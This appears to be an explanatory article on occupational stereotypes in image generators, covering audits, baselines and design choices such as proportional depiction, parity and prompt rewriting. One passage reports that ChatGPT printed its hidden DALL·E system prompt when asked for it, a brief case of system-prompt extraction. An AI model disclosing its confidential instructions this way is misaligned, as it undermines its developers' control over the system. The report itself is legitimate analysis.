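# How image generators handle occupational stereotypes: depicting reality, varying or hiding traits, and refusing

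## What does an image generator draw when a prompt names only a job?

A text-to-image generator is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Examples include Stable Diffusion, whose model files anyone can download, and OpenAI's DALL·E and GPT Image. People use them for stock photos, advertisements and illustrations, and many prompts give a person's occupation and nothing else. The prompt "a software developer", for example, leaves out the developer's gender, race and age. Such a prompt is underspecified, and whatever the generator draws for it when nothing corrects the output is the generator's default.

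A sentence about a software developer can omit the person's gender and appearance, but a photograph usually shows them. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* that an image necessarily contains many details that the prompt does not fix, and the model has to supply them. When prompted for a software developer, image generators have usually drawn a man.

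### How text becomes a picture

Most of the generators that researchers have studied are diffusion models. They are trained on a very large collection of captioned images, mostly from the web. Training adds random noise to each image, a little at a time, until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate what to remove, removes some of it, and repeats these steps about 20 to 1,000 times. Each run starts from different noise, so the same prompt gives different pictures.

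The words come in through a text encoder, which converts the prompt into a list of numbers, its embedding. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use the encoder from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one with a blank prompt, and the program exaggerates the difference between them. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, write this as

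s̃(x, y) = s(x, y) + w · (s(x, y) − s(x, ∅))

where x is the noisy picture, y the prompt, ∅ the blank prompt, and s the network's estimate of which way to change the picture to make it more probable. The number w is the guidance scale, which many tools let the user set. A higher w gives pictures that fit the prompt more closely and resemble one another more.

The network moves noise towards the kind of picture that usually goes with the words in the prompt. If most of those pictures show men, most starting points end at a man, even though no step in the procedure decides gender. To measure how strong this link is, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled nearly 200 million human figures in LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million captioned web images. They found about 42% men and 35% women, with the rest unclear or mixed. For each word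 in a long list of social roles, they then compared the share of women in images whose captions contain the word with the share of women in 100 Stable Diffusion pictures of that role. A straight-line fit from the first share to the second accounts for about 64% of the variation in the second. So a good part of the default comes from how often men and women appear in images captioned with each word.

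Gender stereotypes can come from a generator's word embeddings as well as its training images. For *Bias Begets Bias* (2024), researchers trained a small diffusion model from scratch on equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, but used word embeddings known to associate nursing with women. The model still drew 59.6% of its nurses as women and 55.4% of its philosophers as men. The exact percentages deserve little weight because the pictures were only 64 by 64 pixels and two reviewers sorted them by eye.

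### Where a developer can intervene

At every stage of this process, the developer can change who appears in the pictures. The first stage is the training data, where a developer can remove images, add others or rewrite captions. According to Bianchi and colleagues, OpenAI filtered and rebalanced the data for DALL·E 2, and they found a range of skin tones and both masculine and feminine features in its pictures of occupations. But balanced training images do not guarantee balanced output, as the example of nurses shows, and the developer has to retrain the model after changing the data.

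Fine-tuning is a shorter second round of training, on chosen examples or against a reward model. A reward model is a program that scores pictures for qualities such as beauty or fit to the prompt. Developers can use fine-tuning to balance the mix of people in the pictures, but it can also make the mix less balanced by accident. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that optimising pictures against two common reward models, HPS and ImageReward, turned racially varied subjects into white ones.

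Other interventions leave the trained model unchanged. In prompt rewriting, a language model edits the prompt before the image model receives it, so that "a software developer" might become "a Black woman in her forties working as a software developer". Steering changes the numbers the model computes, for instance by adding the difference between the embeddings of "woman" and "man" to the prompt's embedding. Filters can block a prompt before generation or inspect the finished picture and discard it. These methods have not eliminated the problem. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that four newer generators still lean towards stereotypes on prompts chosen because they evoke one.

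### What to aim for

These tools don't determine what the output should look like. A developer who wants to set people's traits deliberately needs either a target distribution (the share of each group across many pictures of the same prompt) or a design that doesn't require one. The main designs would respond to the same request very differently.

| Design | Rule | 100 requests for "a software developer" |
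|---|---|---|
| Proportional depiction | Match the real shares in a stated population | About 20 women and 80 men, if the population is the US workforce |
| Typical-case depiction | Always draw the most common kind of person in the job | 100 men |
| Parity | Give each group an equal share | 50 women and 50 men |
| Counter-stereotypic depiction | Draw mostly or only the group the stereotype leaves out | 100 women, or close to it |
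| Randomisation | Draw traits by chance from a target chosen for variety | A mix of genders, races and ages, whatever the workforce looks like |
| Obfuscation | Make the traits unreadable | Hands on a keyboard, a figure seen from behind |
| User choice | Leave the traits to the person asking | A question about whom to draw, then that person |
| Refusal | Return no image | 100 messages declining the request |

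Several of these designs are hard to tell apart from one picture. A user who asks once has about a four in five chance of getting a man under proportional depiction, and a one in two chance under parity. Telling the designs apart takes many pictures, and a user who needs a single illustration won't see that many.

### Counting the people in the pictures

An audit therefore has to generate many pictures from one prompt and label each of them. Detecting smaller differences takes more pictures. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, calculate that 100 pictures give a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points either way. With 20 pictures, the margin is about twice that. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 400 pictures per prompt and model for phrases such as "a person, photorealistic". More than 96% of the figures from both GPT Image 1.5 and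 Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image appeared white. Gemini favoured women and GPT favoured men, so one company's gender default does not reliably predict another's.

Labelling is the weaker half of the method because a generated figure has no identity to check a label against. Auditors instead record perceived gender or race, the category that a viewer or a classifier (a program that sorts images) assigns to the figure. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasIG*, compared several classifiers with the judgements of ten trained annotators on 1,000 generated images. CLIP's labels matched the annotators' on sex in 87% of cases, on race in 71% and on age in only 38%. A newer model that they tuned for the task reached 100%, 98.6% and 95.2%, respectively.

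Even a classifier with a perfect score would only match human labels, and people disagree about those labels. Girrbach and colleagues had two annotators label perceived race in 648 images, and the annotators' agreement was 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The classifier agreed with the annotators almost as well, at 0.64. Measuring skin tone instead of race is also unreliable, because lighting alone can shift a face by more than one step on the Monk scale, a standard set of skin tones.

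Luo and colleagues left non-binary people out of their count because nobody can reliably read that identity from a face. They also left out Latino people, who vary too much in appearance for one visual category. An audit with those labels can't measure how often a generator draws Latino software developers, however many the workforce includes.

A head count also doesn't show what the figures are doing. *Strike a POSE* (2026), a study of four generators and 20 occupations, includes pictures in which the man works while the woman in the same job, such as receptionist or veterinarian, poses or smiles at the camera. A generator could therefore meet a gender parity target and still show men working and women posing.

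### What the audits found

Bianchi and colleagues ran one of the first audits, on an early version of Stable Diffusion. They generated 100 pictures for each of ten occupations with the prompt "A photo of the face of" followed by the job, and compared the results with figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The model drew 99% of software developers as white, compared with 56% in the workforce. It drew every nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant as a woman. It also drew most chefs as white and most cooks as non-white, which follows the prestige of the two jobs, even though a larger share of cooks than of chefs is white in the United States. The team labeled the pictures with CLIP, itself a component of Stable Diffusion, and made it choose among only three races, so the figures on race are less precise than they appear.

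In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Naik and Nushi (2023) had three crowd workers label each picture and dropped any picture on which all three differed. The share of women was within five percentage points of the US figure in only eight of 43 occupations for DALL·E 2 and seven for Stable Diffusion. DALL·E 2 drew almost no women as programmers, and in 72% of occupations it drew no Black workers at all. Yet across occupations, the share of women in the pictures closely tracked the real share, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87, so the models ordered the jobs roughly correctly even though the proportions were wrong. Some errors also went against the stereotype, as when Stable Diffusion drew too many women as pilots and police officers.

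In spring 2024, Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025), in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias*, repeated the exercise on Stable Diffusion XL, a later and larger version. They chose 12 occupations, six stereotyped as male and six as female, and generated 100 pictures of each using Bianchi and colleagues' prompt wording. Amazon's Rekognition software labelled the pictures, and one researcher checked the labels. At least 79 of the 100 pictures matched the stereotype in every occupation, with the lowest count for physicists. The table lists six of the occupations with women's share of the US workforce in each. The workforce figure for software developers is the one Sim and colleagues cite, and the rest are 2023 figures from Gupta and Brown.

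| Occupation | Pictures of women | Pictures of men | No label | Women in US workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer | 2 | 92 | 6 | 20.3% |
| Engineer | 1 | 95 | 4 | 16% |
| Scientist | 10 | 89 | 1 | 48% |
| Librarian | 86 | 4 | 10 | 84% |
| Receptionist | 90 | 3 | 7 | 90% |
| Nurse | 95 | 2 | 3 | 87% |

Even if all six unlabelled software developers were women, the share of women would be 8%, well below 20.3%. The occupations were chosen for their stereotypes, so the counts can't be used to estimate results for jobs in general.

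A second audit of the same model found a similar result for programmers but not for nurses. Gupta and Brown generated 100 pictures per occupation from each of four Stable Diffusion versions, using five different wordings, and labelled them with a program called DeepFace. In Stable Diffusion XL, 97% of programmers were men, so the result for programmers has now held up under two labellers and several wordings. But DeepFace also labelled 40% of the nurses as men, where Sim and colleagues had counted 2%. The two audits used different wordings and labellers, and either could explain the gap. One of the researchers checked DeepFace by hand on only 50 pictures and agreed with it on 48. Gupta and Brown also reported that 57.6% of pictures for female-dominated jobs show men, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier audits and needs checking with a second labeller before anyone relies on it.

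### Reproducing a disparity or amplifying it

A generator reproduces a disparity when its pictures are as lopsided as the baseline they are compared with, and amplifies it when they are more lopsided. Pictures that match a stereotype can do either. Among the Stable Diffusion XL receptionists that received a gender label, 97% were women, compared with 90% in the workforce, a modest exaggeration. Among scientists, 10% were women, compared with 48% in the workforce, though that workforce figure includes both physicists and psychologists.

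Roos and colleagues warn that "amplification" means little without a stated baseline. Comparing generated images with the workforce tests whether the data and model together depict the job accurately, while comparing them with the training images tests whether the model adds anything to what was already there. A generator can fail the first test and pass the second simply because the web has few images of women as engineers.

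Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, ran the second test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 62 occupations. They defined amplification for an occupation as

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training images. If 25% of the training images of engineers show women and only 10% of the generated ones do, A is 40 − 25, or 15 points. Averaged over all occupations and four prompt wordings, A came to 12.57 points, so at first sight the model was making its data considerably worse.

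The team then looked at the training captions. People who caption images tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender of 68% of female mechanics, against 30% of male ones. A prompt such as "a photo of the face of a mechanic" resembles the captions that omit gender, and the images with those captions show a higher share of men than the full set. Comparing the output only with images whose captions omit gender reduced the average gap to 8.66 points. Using only images with captions worded much like the prompts reduced it to 4.35. When the team used the training captions as prompts, the gap was 0.68 points.

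About two thirds of the apparent amplification, then, came from comparing dissimilar texts. This finding doesn't help someone who asks for an engineer and gets a man nine times in ten, but it can help developers decide what to fix. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble what users type. Their result also casts doubt on any audit that uses only one wording, since "A portrait photo of an attorney" gave mostly men and "A photo of an attorney at work" gave mostly women.

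Some of what remains arises while the picture forms. Roos and colleagues kept trained models fixed, changed only the sampling settings, and could make the bias weaker or stronger. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, isolate the part due to guidance by splitting a group's total deviation from its target in two:

total bias = (share at the chosen guidance scale − share at a reference scale) + (share at the reference scale − target)

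Suppose the target is 20% women, but the model draws 12% without extra guidance and 2% at the usual guidance setting. The model then accounts for 8 points of the 18-point gap, and guidance accounts for the other 10. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the researchers divide the gap. In tests that included Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2, stronger guidance pushed the output further towards the majority group. This also happened in models that other researchers had already corrected, so a developer who reaches parity at one guidance setting can lose it when a user changes the setting.

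## What would it mean to depict an occupation as it really is?

The 20% target in that example is based on employed software developers in the United States in one year, as one agency defines the job. A company that wants its image generator to match reality first has to choose a population, a year and a definition, and some of these choices change the pictures a great deal.

### Which reality?

Most audits use US figures, although people all over the world use the same generators and a prompt typed in English doesn't reveal which country the user has in mind. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compared pictures of 75 professions with both US and global labour data, and the measured bias changed with the baseline. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) sorted occupations by their share of women in Finland and noted that some would be in a different group in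 another country. In *Generative Discrimination* (2024), a handbook chapter on AI and discrimination law, Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues expect the right depiction of heart surgeons to differ between the United States, India and Mozambique.

The year and the source matter less, at least for jobs with several figures. Sim and colleagues cite 20.3% women among US software developers, and Data USA, a website that presents official statistics, gives 18.6% for 2024. For chief executives, Gupta and Brown use the US Bureau of Labor Statistics figure of 31% for 2023, and the bureau's figure for 2025 is 33.0%.

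How the company defines the job can matter far more. Gupta and Brown had to match the prompt "a cleaner" to an official category. Women make up about 29% of janitors and building cleaners but about 89% of maids and housekeeping cleaners, so they used a weighted average of 46% and advised caution about it. The Stable Diffusion models they tested drew women in 8 to 20% of the pictures. Those shares are at most 21 points too low if "cleaner" means a janitor, and at least 69 points too low if it means a maid. "A CEO" is also ambiguous. Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, put women at about 10% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies, while the Bureau's 33.0% covers the 1.8 million Americans it classes as chief executives.

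Race brings a further difficulty because the official categories overlap. The Bureau reports that 85.3% of chief executives are white, 5.6% Black, 7.0% Asian and 8.4% Hispanic or Latino. These shares add up to more than 100% because Hispanic people may be of any race. A generator can't use them as probabilities until someone decides whether to treat "Latino" as a separate appearance or as an ethnicity shared by people of several appearances.

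The generator also can't choose gender and race independently if its pictures are to match the workforce. According to Data USA, 51.6% of US software developers are white, and women make up 14.4% of those white developers. Since women are 18.6% of all developers, they must be about 23% of developers who aren't white. Choosing each trait separately would make white women 9.6% of the developers pictured, when their true share is 7.4%. Matching the true shares requires data on every combination of traits, but official tables often list each trait separately.

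### People whom nobody has counted

Labour statistics cover jobs, but users also ask for pictures of "a thief" or "a successful person". Naik and Nushi tested prompts about personality and found that image generators depicted "intelligent", "strong-minded" and "rational" people mainly as men, and "affectionate", "warm" and "sensitive" people mainly as women. There are no official statistics on the gender of people with these traits, so nobody can say how far the pictures differ from reality.

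For a proxy, a company could use arrests or convictions in the case of thieves, but those figures also depend on whom the police stop and catch. It could use the make-up of the whole population, which assumes that the trait is evenly spread. Or it could match image search, where anyone can count the results for any phrase. Naik and Nushi describe a 2015 study of image search in which an occupation with 50% women would show about 45% women in the results. A generator that copied those results would copy the slant. Richter and colleagues found that studies of prompts beyond occupations tend to use a 50/50 split as the benchmark, because they have no standard like labour statistics to compare with.

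Rough statistics are sometimes enough to expose an error. Hacker and colleagues report that when the *Washington Post* prompted Stable Diffusion XL for a person receiving social services, it got only non-white people. In the US data the newspaper used, 63% of food stamp recipients were white and 27% were Black, so matching the statistics would have weakened the stereotype. The comparison is loose because food stamps are only one social service, but it is hard to think of a large programme with no white recipients.

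### The typical worker and the lottery

Suppose the company settles on 20.3% women for software developers. "Draw them as they are" could still mean typical-case depiction, which always gives a man, or proportional depiction. Only proportional depiction matches the workforce, but a single picture of one person cannot show a proportion. A proportional design therefore chooses the person's gender at random, with a 20.3% chance of a woman in each picture.

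Typical-case depiction may suit an illustrator who wants the most familiar figure so that viewers recognise a job at a glance, and 14% of responses in Richter and colleagues' survey asked for the dominant gender only. But it gives odd results when a job is almost evenly split. Women are 48% of US scientists in Gupta and Brown's figures, so the generator would always draw a man, but it would always draw a woman if the share rose to 51%.

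The typical case also becomes rarer as more traits are specified. According to Data USA, white men make up 44% of software developers, the largest group when developers are divided by gender and into white and non-white. The largest five-year age band, 30 to 34, holds 18% of developers. If age is unrelated to gender and race, the "typical" developer, a white man aged 30 to 34, represents about 8% of the total.

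Existing generators produce patterns close to both the typical-case and proportional designs, whether or not anyone planned them. Given the names of 67 occupations for *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), Midjourney drew women for 11. Official figures exist for eight of those 11, and in seven of the eight, women make up more than their 47.1% share of all US workers. The seven include dental hygienists (95.0% women) and flight attendants (74.1%). Typical-case depiction would give roughly the same result for those jobs. In *The Digital Mirror*, the generator Ideogram came closer to the proportional design. It drew women in 48.4% of pictures of jobs that are gender-balanced in Finland, and in 98.3% of pictures of jobs where women hold more than 90% of the positions. DALL·E 3 drew women in 3.2% and 46.8%, respectively. The study sorted jobs into broad groups, one of which runs from 60 to 90% women,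 so Ideogram's results could be close for a group and still far off for a particular job.

### Four pictures and a million users

Some tools return four pictures at a time. If each picture shows a woman with probability p, and the pictures don't depend on one another, the chance that none of the four shows a woman is

(1 − p)⁴

For software developers at the real share, this is 0.797⁴, or about 0.40. The table gives the result for each design and the total number of women shown if a million users each receive four pictures.

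| Design | Share of women | Chance of no woman in four pictures | Women in 4 million pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical-case depiction | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Stable Diffusion XL default | 2% | 92% | 80,000 |
| Proportional depiction | 20.3% | 40% | 812,000 |
| Parity | 50% | 6% | 2,000,000 |
| Strict counter-stereotypic depiction | 100% | 0% | 4,000,000 |

A user who sees four pictures, all of men, learns very little about the generator. Stable Diffusion XL almost always produces this result by default, but a generator that matches the workforce exactly also produces it for two users in five. Under proportional depiction, a user needs 14 pictures for a 95% chance of seeing at least one woman. If only 2% of pictures showed women, the user would need 149.

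Under proportional depiction, the million users' combined pictures contain the correct number of women, but about 403,000 of the users see only men. The result changes little with Data USA's figure of 18.6% women, which raises the chance of getting four men from 40% to 44%. Men are missing from many users' pictures of female-dominated jobs for the same reason. Women are 87.3% of registered nurses in the Bureau's 2025 figures, so 58% of users would get four female nurses.

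### The case for matching the workforce

The most obvious argument for proportional depiction is that it is truthful. *Truthful AI* (2021), by Evans and colleagues, distinguishes truthful AI systems, whose verbal statements match the world, from honest ones, whose statements match what the system believes. Richter and colleagues apply this distinction to pictures, calling a generator truthful if its output corresponds to external facts and honest if it faithfully reflects what the generator learned from its training data. They treat fairness as a separate standard that can conflict with both.

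Stable Diffusion XL is untruthful about software developers by that test, because only 2% of those it draws are women. It could still be honest if it learned that share from its training data. A model that learned a share of 12% but drew 2% because of strong guidance would be neither truthful nor honest. A proportional generator that reaches 20.3% through prompt rewriting would be truthful but not honest, because the correct figure comes from outside the model.

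The argument from truth is harder to apply to pictures than to sentences. Plenty of women write software, and a picture of one at a keyboard is not a claim about proportions that could be true or false, as "Most software developers are men" is. The argument therefore works to the extent that people treat each picture as a fair sample of the job, which someone who wants a drawing for a birthday card probably doesn't.

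Proportional depiction is also predictable, provided the company publishes its reference figures. Anyone can then check the output against them, and the target doesn't change with the opinions of the company's staff. Without the figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether women should appear in 29%, 46% or 89% of images of cleaners.

A related argument is that a generator tied to official statistics leaves less room for a hidden agenda. Users who discover that a company has quietly altered their pictures may feel that it is trying to educate them. Richter and colleagues warn that this can backfire, and they recommend that designers who depart from what users expect state their value judgements openly. But choosing a country and a job category is also a judgement, though a less conspicuous one. And if disclosure solves the problem, it does so for parity too, so the argument no longer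 favours statistics over parity. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) argues optimistically that generators make choices about representation visible and let many people test and contest them. But a user with four pictures has too few to do this, unlike an auditor with several hundred.

### The case against

Critics of proportional depiction object that it makes present disparities look normal. Today's workforce partly reflects past exclusion, and a generator that repeats its proportions in millions of pictures could help keep them in place. Naik and Nushi suggest that slanted pictures could spread, reinforce the existing problem and undo earlier efforts to fix it.

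Defenders can reply that showing a disparity doesn't mean approving of it. Showing equal numbers of men and women as engineers may even hide a problem that reformers want people to notice. Defenders can add that for many jobs, the real proportions would be a large improvement on the default. Matching the workforce would mean ten times as many women among the software developers that Stable Diffusion XL depicts. The strength of the objection depends on whether such pictures change what people believe or do.

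The other main objection is that a group can have its correct share overall and still be absent from most of what individual users see, because each user sees only four pictures. A generator could partly fix this by deciding who appears in the four pictures together instead of separately. For example, it could put exactly one woman in 81% of its sets of four software developers and none in the rest. Women's overall share would still be 20.3%, but the proportion of users who see no woman would fall from 40% to 19%.

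Spreading a group evenly across sets of pictures barely helps if the group is small. Black people are 5.6% of US chief executives, so if each picture is drawn independently, 79% of four-picture sets will include no Black executives. Spreading them as evenly as possible lowers that to 78%, the lowest any proportional design can reach, because a 5.6% share is only enough to put one Black executive in 22% of the sets. A company that finds this unacceptable has to show Black executives at more than their actual share or show users more pictures.

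### Discrimination without a discriminatory picture

One picture of a white man as a chief executive wrongs nobody, but Hacker and colleagues argue that a system can discriminate if it returns such pictures almost every time. They call the whole problem generative discrimination. Within it, they distinguish demeaning output, such as a racial insult, which can do harm on its own, from inadequate representation, which appears only across many outputs.

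The argument shifts responsibility from the person who typed the prompt to the company, because that person sees one result, which might be chance, while the company sets the odds for everyone. Hacker and colleagues describe the injury as a constant reminder to some groups that the designers did not have them in mind.

European Union law handles this kind of injury poorly. A claimant under its non-discrimination rules normally has to show a particular disadvantage, such as a refused loan, and it is hard to prove that lopsided pictures of executives led to a lost promotion. Harassment law doesn't require such a loss, but it does require conduct that violates someone's dignity and creates a hostile or degrading environment, which lopsided pictures will seldom do. Hacker and colleagues want the law to recognise intangible harm. They draw on *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which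 the US Supreme Court held that racially separate schools are unequal even if their buildings and teachers are equally good. They say explicitly that they are borrowing the court's reasoning, not equating the two harms.

Their argument establishes that the pattern is the right thing to judge, but not which pattern is right. They list four possible measures of equal representation: the same number from each group, each group's share of society or of the field in question, a desired quota that society hasn't reached yet, and random selection. A generator that matched the software workforce would pass if judged by each group's share of the field, but fail if judged by equal numbers. Hacker and colleagues call the choice an open normative question, though they favour pictures of a more equitable society over copies of existing bias. They also concede that no system can fully represent every group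 in every context.

### Equal shares, or the missing group first

Parity avoids several of these difficulties. It needs no labour statistics, so it works for "a successful person" as well as for "a pilot". It also rarely leaves either gender out of a small set. It avoids singling anyone out for a prompt such as "a thief", where the available statistics are suspect.

Parity is inaccurate for many jobs, however. Women are 9% of US pilots in Gupta and Brown's figures, and a parity generator would show 50%. A supporter of parity can reply that the user asked for a picture of a pilot, not a summary of the profession, and that a woman is a good example of one. That reply weakens the case for proportional depiction as much as it supports parity, because if any pilot will do, no particular mix is required.

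Parity also requires choosing which groups to count. Hacker and colleagues include non-binary people in their example of equal numbers, which would make the target a third for each gender instead of half. Naik and Nushi sorted faces into seven racial categories, so parity would give each 14%. Bianchi and colleagues' audit used three, so each would get 33%. Black people are 12.7% of US workers, so they would appear at about their real rate with seven categories and at more than two and a half times that rate with three.

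Google has described a looser goal. *Imagen 3* (2024), the technical report on one of its image generators, says that the pictures should reflect that "anyone can be a doctor or a nurse". This describes who could hold the job, so any mix satisfies it as long as no group is always missing. Accordingly, one of Google's measures is the percentage of prompts for which every picture falls into the same category. For perceived gender, it fell from 50% with Imagen 2 to about 15% with Imagen 3, although the overall share of masculine figures fell only from 67.3% to 62.5%. The measure depends heavily on the number of pictures per prompt. A generator that depicted men and women in proportion to their share of the workforce would still show software developers of only one gender about 40% of the time with four pictures, and practically never with 100.

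Counter-stereotypic depiction goes further than parity by showing mostly people the stereotype leaves out. Richter and colleagues trace the case for it to affirmative action. Some researchers suggest temporarily over-representing a group, for instance in advertisements, to make people aware of bias. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson defended preferential hiring as compensation for past exclusion, and Thomas Nagel argued that it can serve the common good without injustice. Another argument is that if most other pictures of software developers show men, a generator that draws mostly women brings the mix of pictures a user sees closer to balance.

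The comparison with hiring is weak in one respect, since nobody gets a job from appearing in a generated picture. It also assumes that the role is desirable, and drawing more women as thieves would not compensate anyone. A strict version of the policy would remove men from pictures of software developers altogether, repeating the fault it is meant to correct. If the policy is temporary, someone has to decide when it ends, and labour statistics are the natural evidence to use.

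*Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) found that Stable Diffusion XL drew every CEO as a man, while OpenAI's DALL·E 3 drew 78% of them as women. DALL·E 3 also drew women as 73% of pilots and 65% of AI researchers, though women make up about 26% of real AI researchers. The study describes the change in DALL·E as an improvement. For CEOs, that is true if the target is parity, which DALL·E 3 missed by 28 points and Stable Diffusion XL by 50. But Stable Diffusion XL was closer to the Bureau's figure of 33.0%, missing it by 33 points because it drew no women, while DALL·E 3 missed it by 45.

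## How do systems vary the people they draw, and how well does it work?

In ChatGPT, a language model rewrites the user's request before DALL·E 3 receives it, a step most users never see. OpenAI instructed that model to vary the people it describes, which is one likely reason DALL·E 3 draws many female chief executives. It is easy to get some variety this way, but much harder to get a chosen mix, and some systems have gone from drawing only men to drawing only women.

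### Putting the traits into words

The simplest method adds trait words to the prompt. A program checks whether the prompt describes a person but omits their gender or race. It then picks the missing traits at random, inserts the words and sends the result to the image model. To match the US workforce for "a software developer", it would insert "female" 20.3% of the time and "male" otherwise.

The image model then only has to draw what the prompt describes, which it usually does when the prompt describes one person. In *Embedding Arithmetic*, Sambandham and Schön (2026) used the generator FLUX to make portraits in 12 combinations of gender and race. Two classifiers identified the requested gender in every portrait, and the better one identified the requested race in about 93%.

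The check at the start is the hard part. "A firefighter" needs a gender, "a chess king" doesn't, and "three nurses and a patient" needs four, one for each person. A language model handles these cases better than a word list, so companies have one rewrite the whole prompt. The model identifies the people in the scene and writes a longer description of each.

The language model's instructions come from a system prompt, a text that the developer places before every conversation and that users normally don't see. The developer can edit it in minutes without retraining anything. But the language model now usually picks the traits as well, based on what seems to suit its instructions. An instruction to "be diverse" doesn't specify a proportion, unlike a random number generator set to 20.3% women, which will produce about 203 women in 1,000 pictures.

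### OpenAI's rewriting in 2022 and 2023

In July 2022 OpenAI announced a change to DALL·E 2 for prompts such as "firefighter" that describe a person without giving race or gender. It said the pictures would now "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". OpenAI made the change in the system around the image model and did not describe how it worked. It reported only that users became 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. It gave no starting figure, so the rise could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. The result also doesn't show whether the mix of people resembled the world's population.

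A year later, OpenAI explained much more, including the rewriting step, in its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which describes the model's risks and the tests OpenAI ran. In an early trial, the people in users' pictures tended to be white, young and female. OpenAI therefore tuned how ChatGPT expands vague requests so that the descriptions would specify more varied people. It calls this grounding. When a prompt states people's traits, the image model has fewer to fill in by default.

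OpenAI compared several versions of the prompt-rewriting step. Some used the original system prompt and others a tuned one, and some had a second language model rewrite the prompt again. The scores measure how well the rewritten prompts matched OpenAI's guidelines and are meaningful only relative to one another.

| System prompt | No second rewrite | Second rewrite by GPT-4 | Second rewrite by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
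|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

OpenAI launched the tuned prompt without a second rewrite because this was faster and simpler. That version achieved about a fifth of the best version's improvement. The scores also measure only the prompts, not what appeared in the pictures.

The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation*, a technology news article, reproduces the instructions that ChatGPT printed when asked for them. OpenAI had not confirmed the text, but it was the same across different accounts. By default, ChatGPT had to write four descriptions per request and make them as diverse as possible. It had to state each person's descent and gender. Its choices had to be "grounded in reality", and it could not give everyone in an occupation the same gender or race.

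These aims conflict for jobs held mostly by one gender. If every set of four pictures must include both men and women, women will make up at least 25% of the people shown, although they are only 20.3% of US software developers and 9% of pilots. But writing the four descriptions together lets the language model vary the people within a set, so fewer users see four men.

Rewriting can also change things the user had already decided. In one of OpenAI's examples, a request for tiny potato kings produced an image with a middle-aged Filipino man and a freckled young white woman among the potato citizens. In another, adding the word "Japanese" to a description of an old man reading a newspaper in a park changed the park as well as the man. A trait word can also affect other people in the image. Describing the guitarist in a concert prompt as "Asian" made the violinist beside him look Asian as well,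 though "African" had no such effect. The rewriting step also missed some requests entirely, including one for two bank workers holding signs that read "we the people".

### What OpenAI measured in 2025

In March 2025 OpenAI introduced 4o image generation, which is built into the chat model. It is autoregressive, meaning that it predicts each piece of a picture from the pieces before it, whereas DALL·E works by removing noise. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) gives the most detailed demographic figures the company has released for an image generator. OpenAI gave the new model and DALL·E 3 underspecified prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor", sampled each prompt 20 times and labelled the results automatically.

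| Prompts for one person | DALL·E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Male figures | 86% | 79% |
| Prompts with more than one gender in 20 samples | 35% | 46% |
| Entropy for gender | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| White figures | 90% | 67% |
| Black figures | 0% | 19% |
| Prompts with more than one race in 20 samples | 52% | 85% |
| Entropy for race | 0.13 | 0.36 |

Shannon entropy measures how hard it is to predict the next picture from the shares of each group. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, it is

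H = −Σ pᵢ logₖ(pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of group i and k is the number of groups. If every picture shows a man, H is 0. If half show men and half show women, it is 1. A split of 80 to 20 gives 0.72, and one of 95 to 5 gives 0.29.

Pooling all the figures from 4o gives a split of 79 to 21, which has an entropy of about 0.74. OpenAI reports 0.27. It doesn't explain how it averaged, but it most likely calculated entropy for each prompt and then took the mean. A generator that drew every doctor as a man and every nurse as a woman would have an entropy of 0 for each prompt, but 1 when equal numbers of doctors and nurses were pooled.

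On that reading, single prompts are far more one-sided than the pool. A prompt would have an entropy of 0.27 if about 95% of its pictures showed one gender. Prompts vary around that average. In 54% of them, all 20 samples had the same gender, which gives an entropy of 0, so the other 46% must average about 0.59. A prompt with 17 pictures of one gender and three of the other would have roughly that entropy.

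A generator that drew software developers in proportion to the US workforce would produce 20 pictures all showing the same gender about 1% of the time, and even for pilots the figure would be about 15%. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's prompts weren't all occupations and it gives no figures for single jobs, but a rate of 54% looks much more like typical-case than proportional depiction.

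4o produced a much more even mix of genders when prompted for groups, such as "generate an image of three construction workers". Men made up 56% of the figures, entropy was 0.95, and every prompt produced both genders. Having three people in each picture explains part of the difference, since it gives more chances for a mix. But the gap between 0.95 and 0.27 is too large for that alone, and it suggests that the model varies people within a picture much more readily than from one request to the next.

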